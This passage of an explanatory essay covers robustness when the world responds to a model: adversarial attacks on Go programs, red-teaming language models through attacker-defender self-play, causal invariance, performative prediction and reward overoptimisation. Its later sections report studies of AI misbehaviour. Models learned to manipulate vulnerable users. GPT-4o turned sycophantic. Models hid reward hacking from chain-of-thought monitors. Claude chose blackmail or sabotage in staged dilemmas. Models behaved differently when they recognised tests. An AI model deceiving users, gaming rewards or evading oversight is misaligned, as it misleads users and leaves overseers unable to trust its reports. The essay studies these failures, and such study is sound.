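Since these tests, KataGo's training site has announced the first official release with transformer models, in July 2026, and a switch to them for self-play, in August. Tseng and colleagues' result does not settle whether these models have the same problem, because their transformer was weaker than KataGo and they do not rule out that a much deeper one would avoid it. In an anecdote from August, reported in 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), the champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people can beat the best Go programs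 by playing deliberately chaotic moves. The report does not specify which versions of the programs this applies to.

Attacks and defences followed the same course in quantum computing. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained an attacker to find errors that cause a program for correcting faults in quantum computers to fail. Retraining the program cut the attacker's success rate from 91.2 to 16.2 per cent, but a new attacker, trained from scratch, found a different weakness.

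### Language models that train against each other

Language models now learn in similar ways. *SPADE* (2026) traces this approach from backgammon programs to recent systems such as Language Self-Play (2025), in which writing questions and improving answers reinforce each other without outside data.

In *Breaking the Impasse* (2026), a single model plays both sides of a game, so its opponent improves whenever it does. This makes the estimates of which moves helped very noisy, and the problem is worse when the game favours one side. If the first player wins 70 per cent of games between equally skilled players, a learner that compares every result with the overall average of 50 per cent will give the first player too much credit for winning. The method therefore keeps a separate average for each side.

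Safety researchers use the same approach to train models that attack and models that defend. In *RvB* (2026), a team of attacking models and a team of defending models took turns improving over four rounds. By the end, the defenders' filter stopped 45 per cent of the current attackers' attempts, up from none at the start. It also got better at stopping attacks from earlier rounds. On two fixed collections of harmful prompts, the filter scored 99 and 100 per cent, which *RvB* takes as evidence that it had learned general principles of defence. But the live attackers still got through more than half the time, so the scores on fixed prompts are weak evidence of how well the filter would stop an attacker who can adapt to it.

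*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) also tested models with attack methods that generate new prompts, in addition to fixed prompts. Four such methods succeeded 45 to 62 per cent of the time against the original model, and 23 to 41 per cent of the time against a model from an earlier method of training attackers and defenders together. The model trained with the paper's own method resisted these attacks better, especially when they were in readable language.

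Variety among opponents seems to matter here as it did in laser tag. *GPT-Red* (2026) found that an attacker trained against a defender that did not learn mainly learned to beat that defender and did worse against others. A single attacker trained against nine different frozen defenders found weaknesses specific to each instead of using one attack on all of them.

Old weaknesses can also return. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) had opposing robot programs adapt to each other over eight generations and found that failures recurred. It recommends testing each new version against past opponents as well as the latest one.

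### What a score against known opponents says about new ones

A player's score against a group of opponents is an average, so it can hide a serious weakness. In matching pennies, a player with bias u scores u times the average bias of the opponents. If ten opponents have biases that average zero, every player scores zero against the group, and someone who always shows heads does as well as someone who plays the equilibrium. An eleventh opponent who always shows tails would beat the player who always shows heads in every round, but would only break even against the equilibrium player.

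Game theorists measure this weakness by exploitability, which is how much more the best possible opponent could win than it could against perfect play. In matching pennies, exploitability is the size of u. Nobody can calculate it for Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, but training an attacker against a Go program can give a lower bound on the program's exploitability. A failed attack doesn't give an upper bound, since a longer or different search might have succeeded. In Tseng and colleagues' arms race, some defenders appeared robust because the attackers trained against them had got stuck, but the final attacker beat those defenders too.

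A program's good score predicts its results against new opponents if they come from the same source as the old ones. If it has won all of 300 games against randomly drawn opponents, we can be 95 per cent confident that it would lose less than about 1 per cent of further games against opponents drawn in the same way. An opponent trained after the program's release does not come from that source, because its developer picks it for its ability to win. Even a weakness that randomly drawn opponents would very rarely expose can then lose the program every game.

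For such opponents, reporting how much effort an attack takes is more informative. Tseng and colleagues report each attacker's training compute as a share of the defender's and test how the attacker's win rate falls as the defender searches more. These numbers, too, apply only to the attack methods they tried, and a more efficient method would reduce the effort needed.

All the Go attackers had the advantage of training against a defender that did not change. Tseng and colleagues suggest removing this advantage by letting the defender keep learning during an attack. The attacker would then face a nonstationary environment too, but the defender would keep changing after its last test.

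## Which robustness guarantees survive when the world responds

Claims that a prediction model is robust usually rest on an argument with four premises:

1. Only the inputs change.
2. The mechanism that produces the outcome does not respond to the model.
3. The model has captured that mechanism.
4. The changes arise independently of the deployed system.

The model should therefore do as well after the changes as before. All four premises are reasonable when a model fitted in Austria is used to predict Swiss temperatures from altitude. For a lender, a hospital or a Go program, at least one usually fails. Which one fails determines how much damage results and whether it can be repaired.

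### Dropping the features that change

Changes are rarely confined to the inputs if a model uses every feature that helps it. Suppose exposure to a toxin (X) damages the liver (Y), and the damage raises a laboratory reading (Z):

Y = X + noise
Z = γY + noise

Both noise terms have variance 1. In the hospital that supplied the training data, γ is 1, and the best predictor of Y is the average of X and Z. Its expected squared error is 0.5, compared with 1 when predicting Y from X alone. Other hospitals' equipment may have a different γ. The table shows the errors at those hospitals if the mean of X² is 4.

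| γ in the new hospital | Error using X and Z | Error using only X |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 0 | 2.25 | 1 |
| −1 | 6.50 | 1 |

New equipment changes P(Y|X,Z) but not P(Y|X). Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, call a set of features invariant if its relation to the outcome is the same in every domain. The direct causes of Y form such a set as long as nothing changes the mechanism of Y itself. (A 2016 method by Jonas Peters and others uses this the other way round, searching for invariant sets in order to find causes.)

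Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove that a predictor using only an invariant set of features has the lowest possible worst-case error across all distributions that leave the set's relation to the outcome unchanged. For any other predictor, one of these distributions makes the remaining features useless, and under that distribution the invariant predictor does at least as well.

This protection reduces accuracy in some hospitals. In the example, the predictor that uses only X has twice the error of the other in the original hospital, and a higher error wherever γ is between about 0.54 and 1.86. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues show that the invariant predictor is also better on average if γ varies randomly around zero. If it varies around another value, the invariant predictor is better on average only when the variation is large enough.

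The guarantee assumes that the invariance extends to the new domain, and they stress that no training data can test this assumption. The error also stays constant only if the size of the noise does. If liver damage varied more among heavily exposed people, a hospital with many such patients would see larger errors even if all four premises held.

On real data, giving up non-causal features has not made predictors more accurate in new domains. In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared predictors on 16 tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. In every task, a predictor using all features was more accurate than one using only causal features, both in the original domain and in the new one. The causal predictors' accuracy also fell at least as much between domains.

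*When Shift Happens* (2025) tested whether ordinary methods do well on such tables because most of the features are causes of the outcome. In its synthetic data with 50 features, ordinary methods held up even when many features were effects instead, though no method was best everywhere. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) points out that several causal features in Nastl and Hardt's study had changed their relation to the outcome, while some non-causal features were stable. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen et al., 2024) argues that a benchmark tests causal predictors properly only if spurious correlations reverse or become much weaker in the new domain, as in the bottom rows of the table.

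These replies do not contradict the theorem, but they mean that its assumption failed in some of the real data. Using causal predictors meant accepting lower accuracy for protection against one kind of change, but a different kind occurred in those data.

### The right features but the wrong function

A model can use only causes as inputs and still mispredict the effect, as the straight line fitted to x² does. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the true relation is linear, so that data from one range determine it everywhere. Without such an assumption, the remedy may be to reweight the data if the inputs have shifted, to use selection probabilities if the data were filtered, or to run an experiment if a feedback loop hides the effect.

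A worst-case guarantee covers every distribution of the inputs, including one that people have chosen to fool the model, as long as P(Y|X) stays the same. The changes therefore don't have to arise independently of the model. In the theorem by Góis and colleagues, people's responses even remove the causal rule's remaining errors. An average over test cases gives no such guarantee, as the attacks on Go programs showed.

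But people's responses can also change P(Y|X), as with the budgeting course linked to savings. The worst-case guarantee does not cover this change, even though the course really helps people repay.

### When prevention changes the outcome

Choosing better features does not help if the outcome responds to the prediction. Suppose a clinic predicts a patient's future blood pressure (Y) from its only known cause (X), with both measured from a reference level. A high prediction ŷ leads to preventive treatment and a low one to less treatment than usual, so that

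Y = X − 0.3ŷ + noise,

where the noise has a variance of 1. Before the clinic made predictions, Y was simply X plus noise. A model trained on the old records therefore learns ŷ = X, which had an error of 1 for any distribution of X. Once the clinic uses the model, Y averages 0.7X, and the expected squared error becomes

1 + 0.3² × (mean of X²).

| | Mean of X² is 4 | Mean of X² is 16 |
|---|---|---|
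| ŷ = X, on the old records | 1 | 1 |
| ŷ = X, in use | 1.36 | 2.44 |
| ŷ = X/1.3, in use | 1 | 1 |
| ŷ = X/1.3, if the response grows to 0.5 | 1.09 | 1.38 |

The model uses only a cause of the outcome and had captured the old mechanism exactly, but its error now depends on the inputs and has no upper limit. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) prove a general version in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*. Suppose we fit a model while one predictor is in use, and another predictor then replaces it. For squared error, the model's additional error is the squared strength of the response times the mean squared difference between the two predictors' predictions.

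The predictor X/1.3 brings the error back to 1 because it accounts for the prediction's effect on the outcome. If ŷ = cX, the outcome averages (1 − 0.3c)X, which equals the prediction when c = 1/1.3. This value of c is performatively stable, and repeated retraining would also approach it. The correction works only while the response stays at 0.3, as the last row shows.

A more accurate prediction can also lead to worse care. For a patient with X = 13, a prediction of 13 leads to an average outcome of 9.1. The corrected prediction of 10 is right on average, but the patient's blood pressure is higher because the clinic does less to keep it down.

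### What a robust agent must have learned

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a theorem that seems to support the hope that a sufficiently robust system would have to learn about such responses. The theorem concerns an agent that observes some variables, makes a decision and receives a utility. The agent's regret is how far its expected utility falls short of the best policy's. The agent knows which shift has occurred and must respond without retraining.

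If an agent has no regret under any of a large set of shifts, we can use its policies to recover the causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that influence its utility. The exceptions require exact numerical coincidences. If its regret is small, we can recover an approximate model. The model's errors grow in proportion to the regret, and it may lack some weak causal links. Conversely, Richens and Everitt show that a causal model is enough to find good policies after such shifts.

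An agent's choices can reveal probabilities. Suppose an agent earns a point for correctly guessing whether a lawn is wet or dry. On nights without rain, the lawn stays dry 80 per cent of the time, so the agent guesses dry. If we tell it that somebody will soak the lawn with some probability, it switches to guessing wet when that probability passes 37.5 per cent, because the chance of a dry lawn at that point is 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Someone who knew only the switching point could calculate the 80 per cent. If the same procedure gives 10 per cent for rainy nights, rain must affect the lawn.

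The theorem covers a limited range of shifts. The agent must handle local interventions on every relevant variable in the environment, including those it cannot observe, and random mixtures of these interventions. A local intervention changes a variable's value by a rule that ignores all other variables, for example by fixing the value or adding a constant to it. These shifts do not include selection bias. The task must also be one where the best policy depends on the environment, since otherwise the agent would have nothing to adapt to.

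The theorem also applies only to tasks where the agent's decision does not influence any other cause of its utility. Ordinary classification meets this condition, since labelling a photograph does not change what is in it, but most control and reinforcement learning tasks do not. The clinic's task fails it because the prediction influences the patient's blood pressure, which determines how accurate the prediction was. Lending also fails it when the interest rate affects repayment. The theorem therefore does not show that a robust predictor in the clinic must have learned the response of 0.3.

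Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to extend to such tasks, because the restriction mainly simplifies their proofs. A commentary on the forum LessWrong, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, calls the restriction "pretty major". It also disputes that hiding an observation from the agent is a local intervention, as the paper treats it, because fixing that variable at a constant would also change the variable's other effects. In *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, Ceriscioli (2026) considers the set of tasks that meet the restriction very limited.

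### Agents that change their environment

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove a version without this restriction. It covers, for example, a factory robot that moves tools and transforms products. According to their workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), an earlier form of the result requires anyone recovering the causal model to know already which variables the decision affects directly, and with what probabilities. For the lender, this means knowing how the interest rate changes repayment, which is what we wanted to learn. The earlier form also requires the agent to choose the best policy after every shift, whereas Richens and Everitt allowed some regret.

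The workshop paper includes environments with several agents, but it fixes the policies of all but one, so the others do not adapt. For tasks that unfold over time, it assumes that the rules stay the same. If they change, the procedure has to be repeated. For example, irrigation makes little difference to soil that rain has already soaked, so someone who applied the method to two days in the rainy season would conclude that irrigation does not affect moisture, which is wrong in the dry season.

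Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, take a different approach. Their agents do change the state of the environment, but they face new goals in a single environment instead of new environments. A goal may consist of up to n sub-goals that the agent must reach in order. Suppose that, for every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its policy then determines the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

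√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

In outline, we ask the agent to choose between two goals, such as making a transition happen at most 30 times in 100 attempts or more than 30 times. The agent's choice shows which goal it is more likely to achieve, and varying the threshold of 30 narrows down P.

For n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 if P is 0.5. If P is 0.01, the error can be as large as 0.015, which is larger than P, so even a capable agent may know nothing about rare events. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not have learned any of these probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. Even so, the recovered model had a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

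This theorem allows actions to have consequences, but it requires an environment that the agent can observe fully and whose rules never change. A second robot that learns to use a doorway more often violates this requirement, because the first robot's chance of getting through then changes over time. Handling new goals also takes less causal knowledge than handling new environments. An agent can plan if it knows how often its actions lead to each combination of fire and smoke. It doesn't need to know whether fire causes smoke or smoke causes fire unless something changes, for example when somebody brings in a smoke machine.

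Later papers relax some of the conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) covers agents that see only part of their environment or act at random. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) requires low regret only on average. It shows that an agent's policy then reveals the effects of its actions, but generally not what would have happened in a past case had it acted differently. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) drops the assumption that the agent knows which task or environment it faces, so the agent has to hold its knowledge of the world in memory. This is closer to a lender's or clinic's situation, since people seldom announce that they have started to respond differently.

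### Learning the rule by which others respond

A more optimistic view is that the invariance still holds, but in a larger model that includes the prediction. In the clinic, P(Y|X) depends on the predictor in use, but the rule X − 0.3ŷ gives the average outcome under every predictor. If the clinic knows this rule, it can calculate how accurate a new predictor would be before using it. As Mendler-Dünner and colleagues explain, treating the prediction as an additional input turns the problem back into a covariate shift, so the original argument applies again. Like the objection that apparent violations of independence only show that a variable is missing, this argument depends on whether the larger model's rule is known and stable.

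To learn the rule, the clinic must have recorded its predictions, which few benchmark data sets include. It also needs similar people who received different predictions, as in the Wisconsin study. Without such people, a model can attribute the features' own effect to the predictions. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues showed this using census data with simulated responses. When the features fully determined the old predictions, a model that took those predictions as an input did worse under a new predictor than one that ignored them.

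They describe three kinds of data that solve this problem. The most reliable comes from adding random variation to the predictions. If the clinic adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to its predictions for 10,000 patients, it can estimate the response with a standard error of about 0.02, but its squared error rises from 1 to about 1.42 during the experiment. A bank that did this would be setting interest rates partly at random, which regulations may not permit.

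When predictions fall into categories, researchers can compare cases just above and just below a cut-off, as was done in Wisconsin. If the effects of the features and of the prediction are additive, the result also holds away from the cut-off.

The clinic can also learn the response if its predictor is more complicated than the direct effect of X. Suppose it has used ŷ = X + 0.1X² and is confident that the direct effect is a straight line. The outcomes then average 0.7X − 0.03X². If the direct effect is straight, the curve must come from the predictions, so the response must be 0.03/0.1 = 0.3. If the direct effect is slightly curved, this estimate will be wrong, and the clinic will not be able to detect the error from its records.

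In the simulations, each kind of data let the model predict outcomes under a new predictor about as well as a model trained on data from that predictor. Errors grew when the new predictor differed more from the old one and data were limited, so Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend changing predictors gradually.

They also assume that each person's outcome depends only on that person's own prediction. This assumption fails if treatment is scarce. An experiment on a few patients might find a response of 0.3, but if a new predictor gave everyone high predictions, the clinic could not treat them all, and the average response would be smaller.

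The response also depends partly on people's decisions. Doctors who notice random noise in the predictions may start to ignore them, and a new drug may make treatment more effective. The clinic can prepare for such changes by asking for a guarantee that covers a range of responses. Suppose it knows only that the response is between 0.2 and 0.5 and that the mean of X² is at most 16. Predicting 0.74X then keeps the mean squared error at or below about 1.20 across that range, while predicting X/1.3 could let it reach 1.38.

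*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) develops this idea for systems that keep learning while they act. Each model specifies a set of possible responses to an action instead of a single one. The paper compares the learner's results with what the best policy could achieve if the environment always gave the worst response in the set. Such a model may be much easier to specify and learn than an exact one, but the guarantee holds only if the set includes the real response. If the clinic's response rose to 1, the predictor 0.74X could have a squared error of about 4.7.

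## Tests and training signals that models adapt to

Claims that an AI system is robust are usually based on test scores. If a model behaves well in 1,000 staged dilemmas, its developer may claim that it will also behave well in real ones. This inference works only if neither the dilemmas nor the signal they measure helped shape the model. Otherwise the model's behaviour depends on the test, much as the loan applicants' scores depended on the lender's threshold.

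People call this problem Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) quote its usual wording in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It can affect a model's score in three ways. Developers may train on the measure, so that the model changes in whatever way raises it. They may leave the measure out of training but use it to pick the best-scoring of several models. Or a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it, even if nobody used the test to train or choose the model.

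### Keeping the model with the best score

Suppose a company trains 20 candidate models and releases the one that scores highest on a safety test. The candidates' true quality has a standard deviation of 1, and chance adds an error with the same standard deviation to each score. On average, the winner scores 2.64 points above the typical candidate, but only 1.32 points of that lead reflect better quality, and the rest is luck. A second test with new, independent errors would correct the overestimate, giving an average lead of about 1.32.

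In general, if both quality and error follow a normal distribution, the share of the lead that is real is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

Gao and colleagues call this the regressional form of Goodhart's law, following David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 classification. It inflates scores, but the model with the highest score is still the best choice.

The other forms in the classification can make the highest-scoring option a bad choice. In the extremal form, a relation that holds in ordinary cases fails in extreme ones. For example, longer answers may be better up to a point, after which extra length adds nothing. In the causal form, the measure uses a spurious feature. If informative answers tend to be long and the measure rewards length, a model can score well by padding its answers. In the adversarial form, the model manipulates the measure. Repeating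 the same test with new questions doesn't help in any of these cases, because the error is in what the test rewards.

### How far a reward model can be trusted

Developers often train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model then learns to give answers with a high predicted reward. Gao and colleagues measured what happens when this optimisation goes too far. Because human labels are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its labels, then optimised a language model against these smaller models and tracked both rewards. The predicted reward kept rising, while the true reward rose at first and then fell.

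They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model's answers and the original model's. One way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest predicted reward, which gives a divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n. The true reward then follows

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. For reinforcement learning, the formula is R(d) = d(α − β ln d). The table shows the first formula with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

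| Answers to choose from | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 148 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

With these values, choosing among 22,000 answers is no better than choosing among six. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more labels reduced the decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which optimisation leads to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. Collecting new labels during training should therefore help. Under simplifying assumptions, dividing reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd ln k to the true reward, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. New labels do not remove the part of the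 error that comes from noise.

Some methods train directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for the true reward. A quadratic curve in d fit about equally well, so the evidence that the true reward rises and then falls is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. Correcting for the length of answers did not prevent the decline.

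Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. If M is the number of comparisons and K the allowed divergence, the achievable gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

√min(ln M, K).

Once the amount of optimisation, K, exceeds about ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, more optimisation brings no further gain and may do harm. Doubling the useful amount of optimisation therefore requires squaring the number of comparisons. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in the best reward achieved. If the gain is strictly proportional to √(ln M), increasing the comparisons 500-fold across that range raises it by only 40 per cent.

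In all of these experiments, another model defined the true reward, so the experiments leave out a further source of error. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that people may prefer answers that only appear to be what they want.

### Training on users' approval

That error matters most when the reward comes directly from users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were vulnerable to manipulation. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

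Such behaviour is easy to miss. An auditor who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36 per cent chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user, and would need to read about 149 to reduce that chance to 5 per cent. Average ratings would not reveal the problem either, because the manipulated users give high ratings.

The users in this experiment were simulated, but a milder effect appeared with real ones. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and it became sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. In a passage that Willison quotes, OpenAI explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, so the company could not attribute the problem to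 the ratings alone.

Before the release, OpenAI's evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had generally looked good. But the trial measured whether users liked the model, which is close to what the new reward had trained it for, so it could not provide independent evidence that the reward was safe.

### Training on a model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this reasoning to detect reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the task properly. This works as long as the model tends to mention its shortcuts. That tendency can weaken if the training reward also depends on the written reasoning.

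Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), examines a small training run of this kind. During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

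Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and that their number rose in line with the signs of them.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |

Counting only the mentioned shortcuts would have shown a fall of 10 per cent, and counting words would have shown a much larger fall, even though the problem was growing.

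A monitor of this kind relies on the probability that the model mentions a shortcut if it takes one. Training can reduce this probability when mentioning a shortcut can lower the reward, and here it fell from 89 to 64 per cent. Mentions became a less reliable measure of shortcuts because training had affected whether the model mentioned shortcuts as well as whether it took them. In a comparable run in which the reward was no longer based on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout, which suggests that training on the reasoning caused the drop. However, this was a single small run that did not produce a released model, and the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts.

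OpenAI had already tested this kind of training. In *CoT Monitoring*, its researchers used GPT-4o to detect reward hacking by the stronger model o3-mini by reading its chain of thought (CoT), or written reasoning. This could work far better than looking only at actions and outputs. When the researchers added such a monitor to the reward, a little training made models more capable and better behaved. With enough training, though, models learned to write reasoning that hid their intentions, as *The Most Forbidden Technique* recounts.

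A fall in measured cheating can mean that models cheat less or that their cheating is harder to detect. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) discusses a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less on complex tasks. How much we can infer from this about other tasks depends on whether the developers trained the models on tasks similar to those tested, and on whether the testers judged the finished work or the model's description of it.

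### Training on cases like the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, compared training on cases like a test with training on more distant material. The test used fictional dilemmas in which an AI system could achieve its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the unethical option in 22 per cent of cases on average. The researchers then trained versions of the model on different data and tested them again.

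| Additional training data | Size in tokens | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

In the last row, the user faces the difficult choice and the AI only gives advice in a chat, whereas in the test the AI has to act by itself and can use tools. The advice data were therefore much less like the test, yet they produced the same result with about 1/28 of the text.

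The difference was clearer in a broader automated audit, where training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour and the model trained on advice did best overall. Kutasov and colleagues call training on test-like cases risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on such dilemmas, almost never used blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because the two models also differ in other ways.

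The advice was effective because Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how the model should behave and why. Without this step, the rate of unethical choices was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no additional training, even though the data still did not resemble the test. Using training data unlike the test keeps the test informative, because any improvement must then come from something that the model also applies elsewhere.

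Other training material unlike the test also helped. In one experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Models also improved faster on the dilemmas when their safety training included descriptions of tools they did not need. Earlier safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats. Kutasov and colleagues think that models fall back on patterns from their original training text in situations that safety training does not cover, much as GPT-4 fell back on common words when it could not decode a cipher reliably.

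The team tried many versions of its training data and judged them by their results on the dilemmas, so the dilemmas were not a fully independent test even of the advice data. The best version's score is partly due to selection. Luck is unlikely to explain a fall from 22 to 1 per cent, but the selection may have favoured data that happen to suit these three dilemmas. The broader audit is a partial check on this.

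### Models that recognise a test

A model may recognise a test because descriptions of it appear in the training text. Kutasov and colleagues ruled this out by using models whose original training ended before Anthropic published the dilemmas. But a model can also recognise a test because the situation looks staged, for example when the evidence for blackmail is too convenient.

In experiments from 2025, leading models distinguished transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use with accuracy well above chance, though less reliably than people did. Since then, developers have counted how often models write, unprompted, in their reasoning that they may be in a test. These counts miss cases in which a model detects a test but doesn't write that it has. Training that affects the written reasoning could also lower the counts without making models less likely to detect tests.

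Recognising a test matters only if it changes the model's behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests and mistakes 10 per cent of real situations for tests, it will misbehave in 2 per cent of tests and 9 per cent of real situations. An otherwise identical earlier version that recognised only half the tests would have misbehaved in 5 per cent of them. The developer would see misbehaviour in tests fall from 5 to 2 per cent, although it had stayed at 9 per cent in real use.

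More tests of the same kind would only make the misleading 2 per cent more precise. If the model recognised every test, reweighting the results could not correct that figure either, just as reweighting could not improve the line trained only on inputs from 0 to 1.

A test that looks like fiction could also make a model seem worse than it is in ordinary use. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one of the staged situations when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model treats such a prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continues it as science fiction often would.

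### What independent evidence costs

Developers can reply that they keep some tests out of training, vary their audits and monitor models after release, rather than relying on a single score. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon, for example, covers external testing, monitoring after launch, and whether the model recognises evaluations or deliberately underperforms in them. Each of these measures can restore some of the missing independence, but each has drawbacks.

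A held-out test works as long as its results do not influence the model. In the example of the 20 candidates, a second test gives an unbiased score for the winner only if the company does not also use it to choose the winner. Developers will want to fix any failures they discover, and after a few rounds of fixing and retesting, the test is no longer held out. Replacing it takes many new cases. To be 95 per cent confident that a model fails in fewer than one in 1,000 cases, a developer needs about 3,000 new cases without a single failure. The cases must also stay secret, so outsiders cannot check their quality.

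Varied audits make it harder for a model to do well by adapting to one kind of test. They help less if they share a flaw, such as an automated grader that favours polite answers. They also cover only the weaknesses somebody thought to look for. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which could make its reasoning a less reliable guide to its behaviour. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for it did not yet exist. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude Opus 4.5 would take catastrophic action.

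Monitoring after release shows how a model behaves in real use, so it does not depend on staged situations being convincing. But it detects failures only after they happen, and somebody has to read users' conversations. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains serious misbehaviour, and an automated monitor flags 90 per cent of these and 1 per cent of all others. Out of a million conversations, it would flag about 10,090, only 90 of them real cases. If reviewers could read only 1,000 of the flagged conversations, they would find about nine of the real cases.

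The developer must also decide whether to train on the cases it finds. Doing so turns the monitor into a training signal, and the model may learn to avoid detection instead of misbehaving less. The developer can keep a second monitor whose results never reach training, but then it cannot use those results to correct the model directly. Keeping that monitor separate from training also takes careful engineering. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error at Anthropic exposed about 8 per cent of the written reasoning to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The error went unnoticed long enough to affect two other models.
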